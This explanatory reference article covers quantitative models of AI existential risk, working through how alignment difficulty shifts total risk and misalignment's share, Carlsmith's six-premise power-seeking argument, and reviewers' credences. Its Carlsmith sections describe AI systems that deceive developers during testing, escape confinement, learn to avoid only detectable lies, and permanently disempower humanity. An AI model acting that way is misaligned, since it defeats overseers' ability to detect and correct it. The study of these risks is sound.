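# How estimates of alignment difficulty drive quantitative models of AI catastrophe

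## What the models calculate, and how a share of risk responds to one input

A quantitative model of AI catastrophe estimates how likely artificial intelligence is to cause an existential catastrophe, which is an event that destroys humanity's long-term prospects or drastically and permanently reduces them. Human extinction and a permanent loss of human control over the future would both qualify. Because no such event has happened, modellers work from theoretical argument and expert judgement, and they have no agreed method. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, describes "P(doom)", the informal name for the probability, as a subjective figure that reflects each person's views on how fast AI will develop, how well governments will cope and how difficult alignment is.

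*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) defines an AI system as aligned if it tries to do what its designers or users want. Most quantitative models include an input for the chance that an AI system is misaligned. Raising that input usually raises both the total probability of catastrophe and the share of it that misaligned AI accounts for, but at very different rates.

The misalignment share matters to anyone dividing a budget among risks. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed that where risks are equally tractable, or nobody knows which is more tractable, the ideal portfolio funds each "in proportion to its contribution to total risk". *A critique of The Precipice*, which quotes the rule from Ord's book, objects that he makes hardly any effort to estimate tractability. The objection is fair, though a funder with good tractability estimates would still need the shares.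 *Total existential risk* points out that comparing risks this way also assumes the catastrophes are equally severe.

### Where the risk comes from

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sorts the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by cause. In misuse, a user instructs the AI to cause harm. In misalignment, the AI takes actions that it knows its developer did not intend. Mistakes are harms that the AI causes without realising it, and structural risks come from the interaction of many agents when no single one is at fault. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses three categories (misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks), which it says can overlap and do not cover every risk.

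Calculating a share of risk requires only two categories. Misalignment risk is the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI systems pursuing aims their developers and users did not intend. Other-source risk is the probability of an AI-related catastrophe from any other cause, including deliberate misuse, war, concentration of power, and competitive or social pressure.

Some scenarios could be counted as either misalignment risk or other-source risk, although the calculation treats the two as separate. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung discuss a gradual takeover in which competition drives people to hand over increasing control, until society no longer responds to human feedback. Every system involved might do what its owner asked, so under the definitions above this counts as other-source risk. A modeller could reasonably classify it as loss of control to AI instead, and would then report a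 higher misalignment share while holding the same beliefs about the future.

### How modellers arrive at a number

Multi-premise models break a catastrophe into successive steps. The modeller estimates the probability of each step, assuming the earlier ones have happened, then multiplies the probabilities together. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the best-known example, has six premises. The method also works for misuse. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues quote a formula that multiplies the chance that a dangerous capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it if it does, and the chance that harm follows. However, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that multiplying the same factors for every pathway to disaster would obscure differences between mechanisms, because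 the relevant factors depend on the pathway.

In a Monte Carlo simulation, the modeller gives each uncertain input a probability distribution instead of a single number. A computer draws a value from each distribution, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times to produce a spread of results. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* argues for treating uncertainty about AI in this way. The results are only as reliable as the input distributions. The modeller also has to decide whether the inputs rise and fall together, which Touzet and colleagues say published work on AI risk tends to overlook.

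Direct forecasts give an overall probability without calculating it from intermediate steps. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, compares human and language model answers to one survey question, on the probability that AI advances will cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. Among 1,321 AI researchers, the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. Among 241 language models, the median was 10%, and 88% of the models' answers named loss of control over AI as the most likely primary cause. Kauk thinks the models' answers probably reflect published surveys and other training data, so their agreement is weak evidence about the risk itself. The 88% figure also doesn't measure the share of risk that comes from misalignment, because a respondent would name loss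 of control as the primary cause whether they attributed 55% or 95% of the risk to it.

Forecasting the total risk directly also doesn't show how it would change if alignment turned out harder than the forecaster assumed. Carlsmith adds that forecasting a conclusion directly can hide how many separate things have to happen for it to come true.

### What "alignment difficulty" measures

Some writers use alignment difficulty to mean the probability that people fail to align powerful AI, given that they can build it. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* ranks the possibilities by the technique that would suffice, from alignment by default to cases where alignment is probably impossible in practice. At the easy end, its main concerns are misuse, unusually reckless actors and institutions that mishandle technically easy problems. A follow-up, *How difficult is AI Alignment?*, lists misuse and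 recklessness with training objectives as the key sources of risk at level 1. The scale therefore already links difficulty to misalignment's share of the risk. Deriving a probability of failure from it also requires a forecast of which techniques developers will have, and will use, by the time they need them.

Carlsmith's third premise compares the difficulty of building an aligned system with that of building a misaligned one that still looks attractive enough to deploy. (His premises are about "APS" systems, meaning AI with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness.) On this reading, the important quantity is the "alignment tax", meaning the extra resources the safer method requires or the capability it sacrifices. A method can work and still go unused, because a developer who uses it falls behind one who does not. The tax also matters after deployment because, as Carlsmith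 notes, it puts people at a disadvantage when they use aligned systems to defend against misaligned ones.

Difficulty can also be defined by timing, so that alignment fails if the solution arrives after the systems that need it. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, a 2026 post, measures the problem in person-years. It rates AI safety as harder than making steam engines safe and probably easier than the Apollo programme, gives a rough guess that 10% to 20% of the work is done, and concludes that researchers do not appear to be on track to finish before superintelligence arrives. Under this definition, a five-year delay in AI development would lower the probability of failure even if the technical problem stayed just as hard.

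These quantities are not interchangeable. A 40% chance that alignment will be expensive does not imply a 40% chance that it will fail, because developers might pay for it, or regulators might make them. A modeller who starts from relative difficulty therefore needs another premise to estimate the chance of failure from the cost.

### The share when other risks stay fixed

The formulas and worked figures from this point on are calculations made for this reference, except where the text attributes a number to a named author. Let *a* be the alignment-difficulty parameter, here simply the probability that alignment fails. Let *c* be the probability that misaligned systems permanently disempower humanity, given that alignment has failed. Misalignment risk is then

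*m* = *a* × *c*

Write *o* for other-source risk and assign each catastrophe to one bin only, so that the total is *m* + *o*. The misalignment share is

*s* = *m* / (*m* + *o*)

Suppose that *o* stays the same while *m* changes. The slope of the share, meaning the amount it gains per unit of extra misalignment risk, is *o* / (*m* + *o*)². Multiplying the slope by *m*/*s* converts it into an elasticity, the percentage change in an output for a one per cent change in an input:

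elasticity of *s* with respect to *m* = *o* / (*m* + *o*) = 1 − *s*

Each unit added to *m* adds one unit to the total, so the elasticity of the total is *m* / (*m* + *o*), which equals *s*. The two elasticities add up to one because misalignment risk equals the share multiplied by the total, so any small percentage rise in *m* is split between them. When misalignment is a small part of the danger, the rise goes almost entirely into the share, but more of it goes into the total as *s* grows.

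If *c* is fixed, a one per cent rise in *a* raises *m* by one per cent, so the same elasticities apply to *a*. They no longer apply if whatever makes alignment hard also makes takeover more likely after a failure, as a high alignment tax might, because *c* then rises with *a*. If both rise by one per cent, *m* rises by about two per cent.

Doubling the misalignment risk changes its share of the total most when misalignment and other sources pose similar risks. If the two risks are equal, the odds of misalignment against other sources go from 1:1 to 2:1, and the share rises from 50% to 67%. If the odds are already 80:1, they become 160:1, and the share rises from 98.8% to 99.4%, because other sources made up only 1.2% of the risk to begin with. If the odds are 1:99, they become 2:99, and the share rises from 1% to just under 2%. In general, a small proportional change in *m* moves the share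 *s* by an amount proportional to *s*(1 − *s*), which is largest when *s* is one half.

This holds for proportional changes in *m*. For each percentage point added to *m*, the share rises most at the bottom of the range, where one point can be several times the existing risk.

### When one catastrophe forecloses another

*o* cannot stay fixed across the whole range, because with *o* at 5%, a misalignment risk of 97% would give a total of 102%. If a misaligned takeover has already ended humanity's prospects, misuse cannot end them again. Statisticians call such events competing risks. The medical study *Estimating disease incidence rates and transition probabilities in elderly patients* describes the standard set-up, in which researchers follow each patient until the first of several possible events, after which the others can no longer be observed.

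Let *q* be the residual risk, the probability of catastrophe from other sources given that no misaligned takeover occurs. Then

*o* = *q*(1 − *m*)

and the share becomes *m* / (*m* + *q*(1 − *m*)). The expression is simpler in odds, where the odds of a probability are that probability divided by one minus itself. Dividing *s* by 1 − *s* cancels the total and leaves

*s* / (1 − *s*) = *m* / (*q*(1 − *m*)) = (odds of *m*) / *q*

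When *q* is 5%, dividing the odds by *q* multiplies them by 20. A misalignment risk of 20% has odds of 0.25, which become odds of 5 to 1, or a share of 83%. The table repeats the calculation for a low and a high misalignment risk. Its last two columns give elasticities, which still add up to one.

| Misalignment risk *m* | Other-source risk *o* | Total risk | Misalignment share *s* | Elasticity of total | Elasticity of share |
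|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.9% | 6.9% | 29% | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| 20% | 4.0% | 24.0% | 83% | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| 80% | 1.0% | 81.0% | 99% | 0.94 | 0.06 |

Raising *m* from 2% to 20% adds 54 percentage points to the share and 17 to the total, while raising it from 20% to 80% adds 15 to the share and 57 to the total. The two risks are equal when the odds of *m* equal *q*, here at a misalignment risk of about 4.8%, and most of the change in the share occurs within a few multiples of that figure. Two people who put *m* at 50% and 80% disagree a great deal about how likely a catastrophe is but very little about its likely cause, since their shares are 95% and 99%.

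Competing risks also limit how much work on other sources can reduce the total. Eliminating *q* would lower the total from 6.9% to 2% in the first row of the table, but only from 81% to 80% in the last row.

The order of events also affects the share. The formula counts misaligned takeover first and applies the risk of other catastrophes to the probability that remains. If other catastrophes come first instead, with a probability of 5%, and misaligned takeover has a probability of 80% when they do not occur, then misalignment risk is 80% of 95%, or 76%. The total is 81% in either order, but misalignment's share of it drops from 99% to 94%.

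### When successful alignment raises the other risks

The calculation so far uses one value of *q* for every world without a misaligned takeover. But humanity might avoid takeover because alignment succeeded or because a misaligned system never managed to seize power, and the other dangers may differ between these two cases. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung give a reason to expect a difference. An AGI that reliably pursues its operators' goals will also pursue bad ones, and a small group in control of it could have enough power to subjugate everyone else. Such a group could not steer a badly misaligned AGI, so it could not use one to carry out a long plan such as setting up a dictatorship.

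The two philosophers check this reasoning against current techniques. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, makes the model more helpful and honest, and to that extent more useful to someone seeking hazardous information. Training for harmlessness counteracts this, but users commonly find ways around it, and a small amount of further training can remove it. Designers can also use the same techniques to replace a system's goals with their own. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that some influential alignment methods plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, though they call the matter "necessarily speculative".

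They do not think the tradeoff is inescapable. An AGI with the firm goal of resisting misuse might prevent most of it. Alignment also comes in degrees. A partly aligned system might be safe enough to avert takeover without being steerable enough for a tyrant to use, or it might permit one catastrophic misuse while doing little to prevent takeover. Social measures, such as slowing a race between developers, would probably reduce both risks at once. How far *q* rises with successful alignment is, in their view, an empirical question to be settled separately for each technique.

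In the formula, the change is to split *q* in two. Let *q*₁ be the residual risk if alignment succeeds and *q*₂ the residual risk if alignment fails but no takeover follows. Then

*o* = (1 − *a*) × *q*₁ + *a* × (1 − *c*) × *q*₂

Raising *a* now adds misalignment risk but also makes it less likely that people will have steerable AI to misuse. The total risk goes up only if *c* + (1 − *c*)*q*₂ is greater than *q*₁, which means that the overall danger is greater when alignment fails than when it succeeds.

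Total risk and the share due to misalignment can move in opposite directions. In an example with invented numbers, *c* is 10%, *q*₁ is 20% and *q*₂ is 5%. If the probability of alignment failure rises from 10% to 80%, misalignment risk rises from 1% to 8%, while other-source risk falls from about 18.5% to 7.6%. The total therefore falls from 19.5% to 15.6%, while the misalignment share rises from 5% to 51%. If *q* stayed at 20% throughout, the share would reach only 30%.

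The total drops only if takeover is unlikely even after alignment has failed. Many people who worry about misalignment would reject a *c* of 10%. With *c* at 80% and the other inputs unchanged, the same rise in *a* raises the total from 26% to 69% and the share from 31% to 93%.

### Small changes and plausible ranges

An elasticity describes the effect of a small change from one starting point. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) defines this kind of local sensitivity as the partial derivative of an output with respect to one parameter at a chosen point, and cautions that the conclusions depend entirely on that point. Francom and Nachtsheim (2025), in *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice*, contrast local sensitivity with global sensitivity analysis, which covers the entire space of possible inputs.

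The local figure is enough if the model is linear, because the slope is then the same everywhere, but modellers can rarely rely on this. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (2017) found that only 8% of the papers it reviewed definitely used a linear model, and that over half included clearly nonlinear models.

In the competing-risks formula with a constant *q*, total risk is linear in *m*, but misalignment's share of it is not. With *q* at 5%, every extra percentage point of misalignment risk adds 0.95 points to the total. The same extra point adds about 10.5 points to the share when *m* is 2%, 0.9 when it is 20%, and less than 0.1 when it is 80%. Lowering *m* from 80% to 2% cuts the share by 70 points, but someone who tested only values near 80% would conclude that alignment difficulty hardly affects it.

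Such a sweep is reasonable to ask for because informed people differ widely on how hard alignment is. Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, argues in *Alignment is not solved* that the problem increasingly looks solvable. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, his colleague Evan Hubinger defends the claim in the title, though he considers most current language models pretty well aligned. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports researcher Ryan Greenblatt's view that political will for international coordination and significant investment in safety could bring existential risk from misalignment down to 7%. He calls the risk "very elastic to how much people try".

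Greenblatt's elasticity is the response of *m* to effort, and the effect of a given effort on the share depends on the starting value of *m*. When *m* is 7% and *q* is 5%, misalignment accounts for 60% of total risk, and halving *m* to 3.5% would lower that share to 42%. With the same *q*, halving *m* from 80% to 40% would reduce total risk by much more, from 81% to 43%, but misalignment would still account for 93% of the remaining risk.

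## Carlsmith's six-premise model of power-seeking AI

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* in 2021 while working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He later cut it to less than half its length for the Oxford University Press collection *Essays on Longtermism*. The argument covers one route to catastrophe, in which people deploy AI systems that seek power nobody intended them to have, and those systems permanently disempower humanity. Carlsmith estimates how likely this is by 2070, a date he chose because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether his claims proved true.

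### The premises and their credences

Carlsmith's premises are about APS systems. Such a system must outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, engineering or persuasion. It must also plan using models of the world accurate enough to represent the effects of gaining and keeping power over humans.

| Premise | What has to be true by 2070 | Credence (2021) | Running product |
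|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasibility | Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways once deployed are much harder to develop than ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Power-seeking | Some deployed APS systems meet inputs on which they do seek power in unintended ways, together causing over $1 trillion of damage in 2021 dollars | 65% | 13.5% |
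| 5. Disempowerment | Some of this power-seeking grows until, in aggregate, it permanently disempowers more or less all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. Catastrophe | This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Most of the short names come from the philosopher David Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show*, which restates the premises as unconditional claims. Carlsmith makes each premise conditional on the ones before it so that he can multiply their probabilities. For example, his 40% for disempowerment is the probability that power-seeking scales up to that point if misaligned systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage. In 2021, he thought the unconditional probability of disempowerment was far lower.

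Carlsmith bases the feasibility figure on his own forecast of AI progress, which draws on other research at Open Philanthropy. He uses "incentives" in a broad sense. If people want tables and the only tables anyone can make are flammable, there are incentives to make flammable tables, even though buyers would prefer safer ones. He gives a 20% chance that the incentives premise is false, mainly because collections of specialised systems, or neural networks that do not really plan, might do the same work. He estimates that a trillion dollars is roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and sees a very big gap between damage on that scale and the loss of human control. He admits he has thought little about the last premise.

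The product of the six premises' probabilities is 5.1%, which Carlsmith rounds to about 5%. He would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that do not strictly fit the premises, though he calls this adjustment unprincipled and considers differences of that size noise.

### Changing the alignment premise alone

The remaining calculations are this reference's own, except where the text attributes a figure to Carlsmith. Multiplying his other five credences gives 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.128, so if these stay fixed, the total is 12.8% of the credence in premise 3. The last column below sets feasibility and incentives to 1, for readers who assume that developers will be able to build APS systems and will want to.

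| Alignment difficulty (premise 3) | Total, other credences as in 2021 | Total, premises 1 and 2 certain |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3% | 2.5% |
| 20% | 2.6% | 4.9% |
| 40% (Carlsmith) | 5.1% | 9.9% |
| 60% | 7.7% | 14.8% |
| 80% | 10.3% | 19.8% |
| 100% | 12.8% | 24.7% |

Someone who is certain that alignment is much harder, and who accepts Carlsmith's other numbers, therefore gets a risk of only 12.8%. This is partly because those numbers imply a 48% chance that APS systems will not be feasible by 2070 or that nobody will have a strong incentive to build them. The last three premises also have only about a one-in-four chance of all being true, even if the first three are.

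Doubling premise 3 from 40% to 80% moves 20.8 percentage points of probability out of worlds where alignment is manageable. Only 5.1 of those points go to worlds that end in catastrophe. Nearly all of the other 15.7 go to worlds where alignment is much harder but people prevent or contain the trillion-dollar failures. Anyone who varies premise 3 alone assumes that becoming more confident that alignment is hard gives no reason to change the estimate of how well humanity would cope if it is.

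The total is the product of the six credences, so its elasticity with respect to each one is 1: raising any credence by a given percentage, with the others held fixed, raises the total by the same percentage. A 10% rise in premise 3, from 40% to 44%, raises the total by 10%, and so does a 10% rise in premise 1, from 65% to 71.5%. This agrees with the earlier formula, in which the elasticity of the total equals the misalignment share, because Carlsmith counts only catastrophes from misaligned systems, which makes that share 1.

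Because the elasticities are equal, one premise can matter more than another only if the ratio between its highest and lowest plausible values is larger. Reasonable people might put alignment difficulty anywhere from 10% to 80%, which changes the total eightfold. If they put the catastrophe premise between 80% and 100%, the total changes by a quarter. Carlsmith's starting values also limit how far each credence can rise. He gives both alignment difficulty and disempowerment 40%, so the chance that humanity could contain a misaligned AI lowers the total as much as the chance that alignment isn't hard. Raising either premise to 100% would multiply the total by 2.5. The multiplier would be 1.5 for feasibility or power-seeking.

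In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his total had risen to more than 10%. He did not publish revised credences for the premises, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from alignment. Raising premise 3 alone to 78% would bring the total to 10%. Treating feasibility and incentives as certain would bring it to 9.9%, with no change in his view of alignment. The two revisions produce almost the same total but have very different implications for someone deciding whether to fund alignment research.

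Carlsmith's estimate was higher still in November 2025, when *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* gave a "double-digit" probability that the technology AI companies are building will destroy the entire future of the human species. This estimate is also broader, because it is not limited to 2070 or to the six premises. He wrote that he had become more pessimistic after working through the most promising plan he knew for aligning superintelligence, which he summarises as getting lucky or having AI systems solve the problem. This suggests that alignment difficulty, or the premises after it, is one source of his concern, but he gives no number for it that could be used in the model.

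### Difficulty relative to a tempting alternative

Premise 3 compares two engineering tasks, so a change in either one affects it. Carlsmith distinguishes two standards for the aligned system. For this premise, a *fully* aligned system would not seek power in unintended ways on any physically possible input. A *practically* aligned system only has to avoid doing so on the inputs it will actually receive. He expects full alignment to be very difficult, particularly if developers keep selecting systems by their measured behaviour without directly controlling or understanding their objectives. Premise 3 uses the practical standard, which he finds much harder to assess.

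Practical alignment depends on a system's abilities and surroundings as well as its objectives. Developers might achieve it by restricting what a system can do, giving it only short-term goals, or monitoring it closely enough that seeking power would never benefit it. Carlsmith also thinks that training strongly against observable power-seeking might help a lot. These possibilities lower the probability of premise 3 even if nobody learns to build a system that would be safe in every circumstance.

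The comparison also depends on how easily developers can build a misaligned system that people still want to use. In Carlsmith's example, if household robots with the wrong objectives kill people's cats, companies will probably struggle to make a profitable robot, and few cats will die. Similarly, if engineers could not stop aeroplanes from crashing, most people would not fly. A technology can be extremely hard to make safe and still cause little harm if its failures are obvious before anyone relies on it.

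Carlsmith worries about systems whose failures are not obvious. He imagines scientists breeding chimpanzees much cleverer than humans. The chimpanzees would design vaccines and win elections for whoever supplied the right rewards, but would take power if they had the chance. Someone would still put them to work during a pandemic, or when a rival was about to gain the advantage. An APS system might be tempting to deploy because it is similarly useful, or because it deceives its developers during testing. Carlsmith considers such deception possible, but only under fairly specific conditions. The system would have to care about being deployed, stand to gain enough from it, and escape detection by people looking for deception. This uncertainty is part of why he puts the premise no higher than 40%.

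*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) divides the argument differently. Its misalignment step is only that some capable AI systems will develop goals misaligned with human goals. A reader who expects misaligned systems to appear but to reveal themselves in testing could consistently give Hadshar's step 95% and Carlsmith's premise 3 only 30%. Copying a probability from one version to the other would therefore misrepresent that reader's view.

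For the same reason, the parameter *a* from the earlier formulas, the probability that alignment fails, corresponds most closely to the product of premises 3 and 4, not to premise 3 alone. This product is the probability that alignment is much harder and that deployed systems then seek power on a large scale. With Carlsmith's credences it is 26%, given that APS systems are feasible and in demand. The chance of takeover after a failure, *c*, corresponds to his 40% for disempowerment.

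If a reader believes that alignment has an 80% chance of failing badly in practice, setting the product of premises 3 and 4 to 80% captures that belief and gives a total of 15.8%, with the other premises unchanged. Entering 80% as premise 3 alone gives only 10.3%, because premise 4 then lowers the chance of serious failure to 52%.

### How difficulty affects the later premises

Carlsmith estimates premises 4 and 5 on the assumption that premise 3 is true, so greater confidence in premise 3 is not in itself a reason to change them. But "much harder" could mean that aligned systems take an extra year to develop or that nobody can build them for decades. Evidence that raises premise 3 from 40% to 80% will usually also make the severe cases more likely, and power-seeking and disempowerment are more probable in those cases.

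One of Carlsmith's main reasons for doubting premise 4 is that he expects warning shots, meaning cases in which weaker systems try to deceive people, escape confinement or acquire resources, and get caught. Society could respond to these before anything worse happened. But he also describes ways this response could fail. When alignment is hard, the available remedies may treat only the symptoms. For example, developers who penalise a system for lying may train it to avoid only the lies they would detect. More capable systems also predict more accurately which attempts would fail, so warning shots could become rarer while the underlying problem remained, and developers might conclude that they had solved it.

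If large failures occur, premise 5 depends on whether people can correct them, and Carlsmith thinks they might. Companies could recall products, governments could pass laws or sign treaties, and a frightening enough incident could lead to bans that would otherwise be impossible. He points to nuclear power, which countries such as the United States cut back after high-profile accidents. But even if AI improves gradually, he expects failures to continue unless someone has an alignment method that keeps working as systems become more capable and costs little enough to compete with riskier methods. An adequate response would probably have to address at least one of the original causes, which he lists as the difficulty of alignment, the incentive to deploy anyway, and the number of actors able to take the risk.

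Carlsmith also notes that the difficulty of alignment affects every developer's systems at once, even if the developers never coordinate. A careless company may still produce a safe system if alignment is easy, but if it is hard, safety depends on every capable developer being cautious, which becomes less likely as more developers acquire the technology.

The next table shows how the total changes when premises 4 and 5 vary along with premise 3. The values in every row except Carlsmith's are invented for illustration.

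| Scenario | Premise 3 | Premise 4 | Premise 5 | Total | Total, premises 1 and 2 certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment easier, later premises fall too | 20% | 45% | 20% | 0.9% | 1.7% |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | 40% | 65% | 40% | 5.1% | 9.9% |
| Alignment harder, later premises unchanged | 80% | 65% | 40% | 10.3% | 19.8% |
| Alignment harder, later premises rise too | 80% | 85% | 70% | 23.5% | 45.2% |
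| Alignment visibly harder, society reacts | 80% | 50% | 30% | 5.9% | 11.4% |

When premise 3 doubles and the two later premises rise with it, the total increases 4.6-fold. Premise 3 contributes a factor of 2, and the two later premises together contribute a factor of 2.3. A calculation that changed only premise 3, the one with "alignment difficulty" in its name, would miss more than half of the effect in proportional terms.

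Raising premises 4 and 5 to 85% and 70% requires a considerable change of mind. Suppose that both premises hold 10% of the time if alignment is hard but feasible, and 70% of the time if it is extremely hard. Carlsmith's credences give them a joint probability of 26%, which corresponds to about a 27% chance of the extreme case, given that premise 3 is true. The higher figures would require raising that chance to about 83%. A reader who has grown more confident in premise 3, but still expects alignment to be feasible with enough effort, should end up much closer to 10.3% than to 23.5%.

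The last row is a reason not to assume that the premises' probabilities always rise together. If alignment were difficult in an obvious way, AI products could be unreliable, the public could become alarmed, and strict regulation could come early. Premises 4 and 5 might then fall as premise 3 rose, leaving the total almost unchanged. If the problems were obvious enough, premise 3 would fall too, because nobody would find the systems attractive. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether alignment problems will be visible. Carlsmith gives reasons to expect capable systems to hide them, but he also expects ordinary testing to reveal many that don't involve successful deception.

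### The range of totals and the problems with long arguments

Carlsmith tested the model's sensitivity by entering low and high estimates for the premises. In a footnote to *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* he reports overall probabilities from about 1% to about 40%, though elsewhere he gives the low end as 0.1%. His central estimate also moved between roughly 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. He sees this instability as another reason not to put much weight on the numbers.

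Raising premise 3 alone cannot produce the upper end of that range, because even at 100% it gives a total of only 12.8%. Several premises have to rise together, although none has to be extreme. Six premises at 86% each give a total of 40%, while six at 46% each give about 1%. Two people who disagree moderately about each premise can therefore differ fortyfold in their estimates of the total risk.

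Carlsmith also tried drawing each premise's probability at random from a range. This narrowed the results somewhat, but he cautions that such sampling misses certain kinds of correlation. Independent draws usually pair a high probability for one premise with a middling or low one for another, so the extremes partly cancel. If alignment difficulty pushes premises 3, 4 and 5 in the same direction, independent sampling understates the spread of the results.

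Carlsmith sets out three worries about assigning probabilities to the steps of a long argument, citing the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's discussion of the "Multiple Stage Fallacy". One is that people may not fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true, and so treat the premises as less correlated than they are. If they did this with the alignment premise, they would estimate premises 4 and 5 with today's world in mind, where companies can still fix misbehaving systems. Those estimates would be too low for a world in which companies had already deployed powerful systems that they could not align.

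Another worry is that the total may depend on how many premises the argument has. People hesitate to give any claim a very high probability, so each extra premise tends to lower the result. If a modeller added five premises that were certain to be true, but cautiously gave each one 95%, the total would fall by 23% when it should have stayed the same.

The conclusion could also be true even if a premise is false, as Carlsmith accepts of his own argument. Someone might release a dangerous system by accident, even though nobody found it attractive to deploy, or build one out of scientific curiosity without any strong incentive. Systems that fall short of the APS definition might also seek power. The product of his six probabilities is therefore a lower bound on the probability of catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. These extra routes also make the total less sensitive to premise 3. If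 they add 1.5 percentage points whatever the value of premise 3, the total is 6.6% and its elasticity with respect to premise 3 drops from 1 to about 0.77.

Carlsmith does not think these worries show that another method would be better, since some outcomes do require many things to happen. As a partial check, he restates the argument with three premises. He assigns 65% to APS systems becoming feasible, 35% to practically aligned systems being much more difficult to build than misaligned ones that are still attractive to deploy, and 20% to deployed misaligned systems disempowering humans on a scale that amounts to existential catastrophe. The 35% is below his original 40% because it no longer assumes strong incentives to build APS systems, and without those incentives fewer misaligned systems would look worth deploying.

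The shorter version gives 4.6%, which Carlsmith again rounds to about 5%. The unrounded estimate is 13% of the probability he gives the middle premise, compared with 12.8% before, so its dependence on alignment difficulty is almost unchanged. The similar results are weak evidence that the number of premises doesn't distort the estimate, because he deliberately kept his probabilities consistent across versions and was used to thinking in terms of the original six. He doubts the exercise does much to remove the biases. He also rewrote both versions as arguments that humanity will be fine, and reached about 95% each time.

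Shortening the argument does change what a reader has to revise. The 20% for the last premise now covers warning shots, regulation, competition and containment together. A reader who raises only the middle premise, to 80%, gets 10.4%. To reach the 23.5% from the earlier illustration, they would also have to raise the last premise to about 45%, and the shorter argument has no separate steps that show why.

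### Risks that the model leaves out

Carlsmith says in another footnote that his total excludes scenarios in which AI gives power to the wrong people, or in which misalignment causes an existential catastrophe without any power-seeking. Hadshar likewise treats misaligned power-seeking as only one class of loss-of-control risk.

The model implies a misalignment share of 100%, but it excludes catastrophes that people deliberately cause with AI. Those belong to other-source risk, so including them would lower the share. The model also excludes misalignment without power-seeking, which would add to both the numerator and the total because it is misalignment risk. Carlsmith's example is an AI that manages an electricity grid and, during certain storms, sends power to only one of the two towns it should supply. That fault doesn't threaten humanity's future, and he thinks power-seeking accounts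 for most of the existential risk from misalignment, though he gives no figure for the remainder.

Calculating misalignment's share of the risk therefore requires an outside estimate of the residual risk *q* from other sources, using the same 2070 deadline and the same standard of existential catastrophe. With Carlsmith's 5.1% as the misalignment risk, the share is 84% if *q* is 1%, 52% if *q* is 5%, and 21% if *q* is 20%. His credences are the same in all three cases, so the differences come entirely from the outside estimate.

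With *q* fixed at 5%, raising premise 3 alone to 80% increases the share from 52% to 70%. Also raising premises 4 and 5, to 85% and 70%, increases it to 86%. The share is also sensitive to adjustments that Carlsmith considers too small to matter. Adding about two percentage points for power-seeking scenarios outside the six premises would bring the misalignment risk to 7% and the share to 60%.

Carlsmith takes the excluded risks seriously. In his 2025 post, he names misuse by power-seeking humans as a long-term risk separate from misalignment. He also says that he cares about AI-powered authoritarianism, though he expects to emphasize misalignment more than a typical colleague at Anthropic would. He does not give a probability for either risk.

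## The same premises filled in by reviewers and superforecasters

Open Philanthropy asked other people to review Carlsmith's draft and give their own probability for each premise. It published twelve reviewers' answers, with their permission, between 2021 and 2023. Because the reviewers all assessed the same argument, their answers show how much of the disagreement about the overall probability comes from disagreement about alignment.

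Most reviewers, including Aschenbrenner (2021) and Ben Garfinkel, filled in a standard questionnaire titled *Alignment report reviewer questions*. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, instead wrote *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, which uses Carlsmith's three-premise version. The reviewers saw Carlsmith's probabilities before giving their own, and Aschenbrenner accepted some of them, so answers close to Carlsmith's are weak evidence that he is right.

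### The reviewers' credences

The table lists the reviewers in order of their credence in the alignment premise.

| Reviewer | Feasibility | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | Power-seeking | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | no answer | 2% |
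| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
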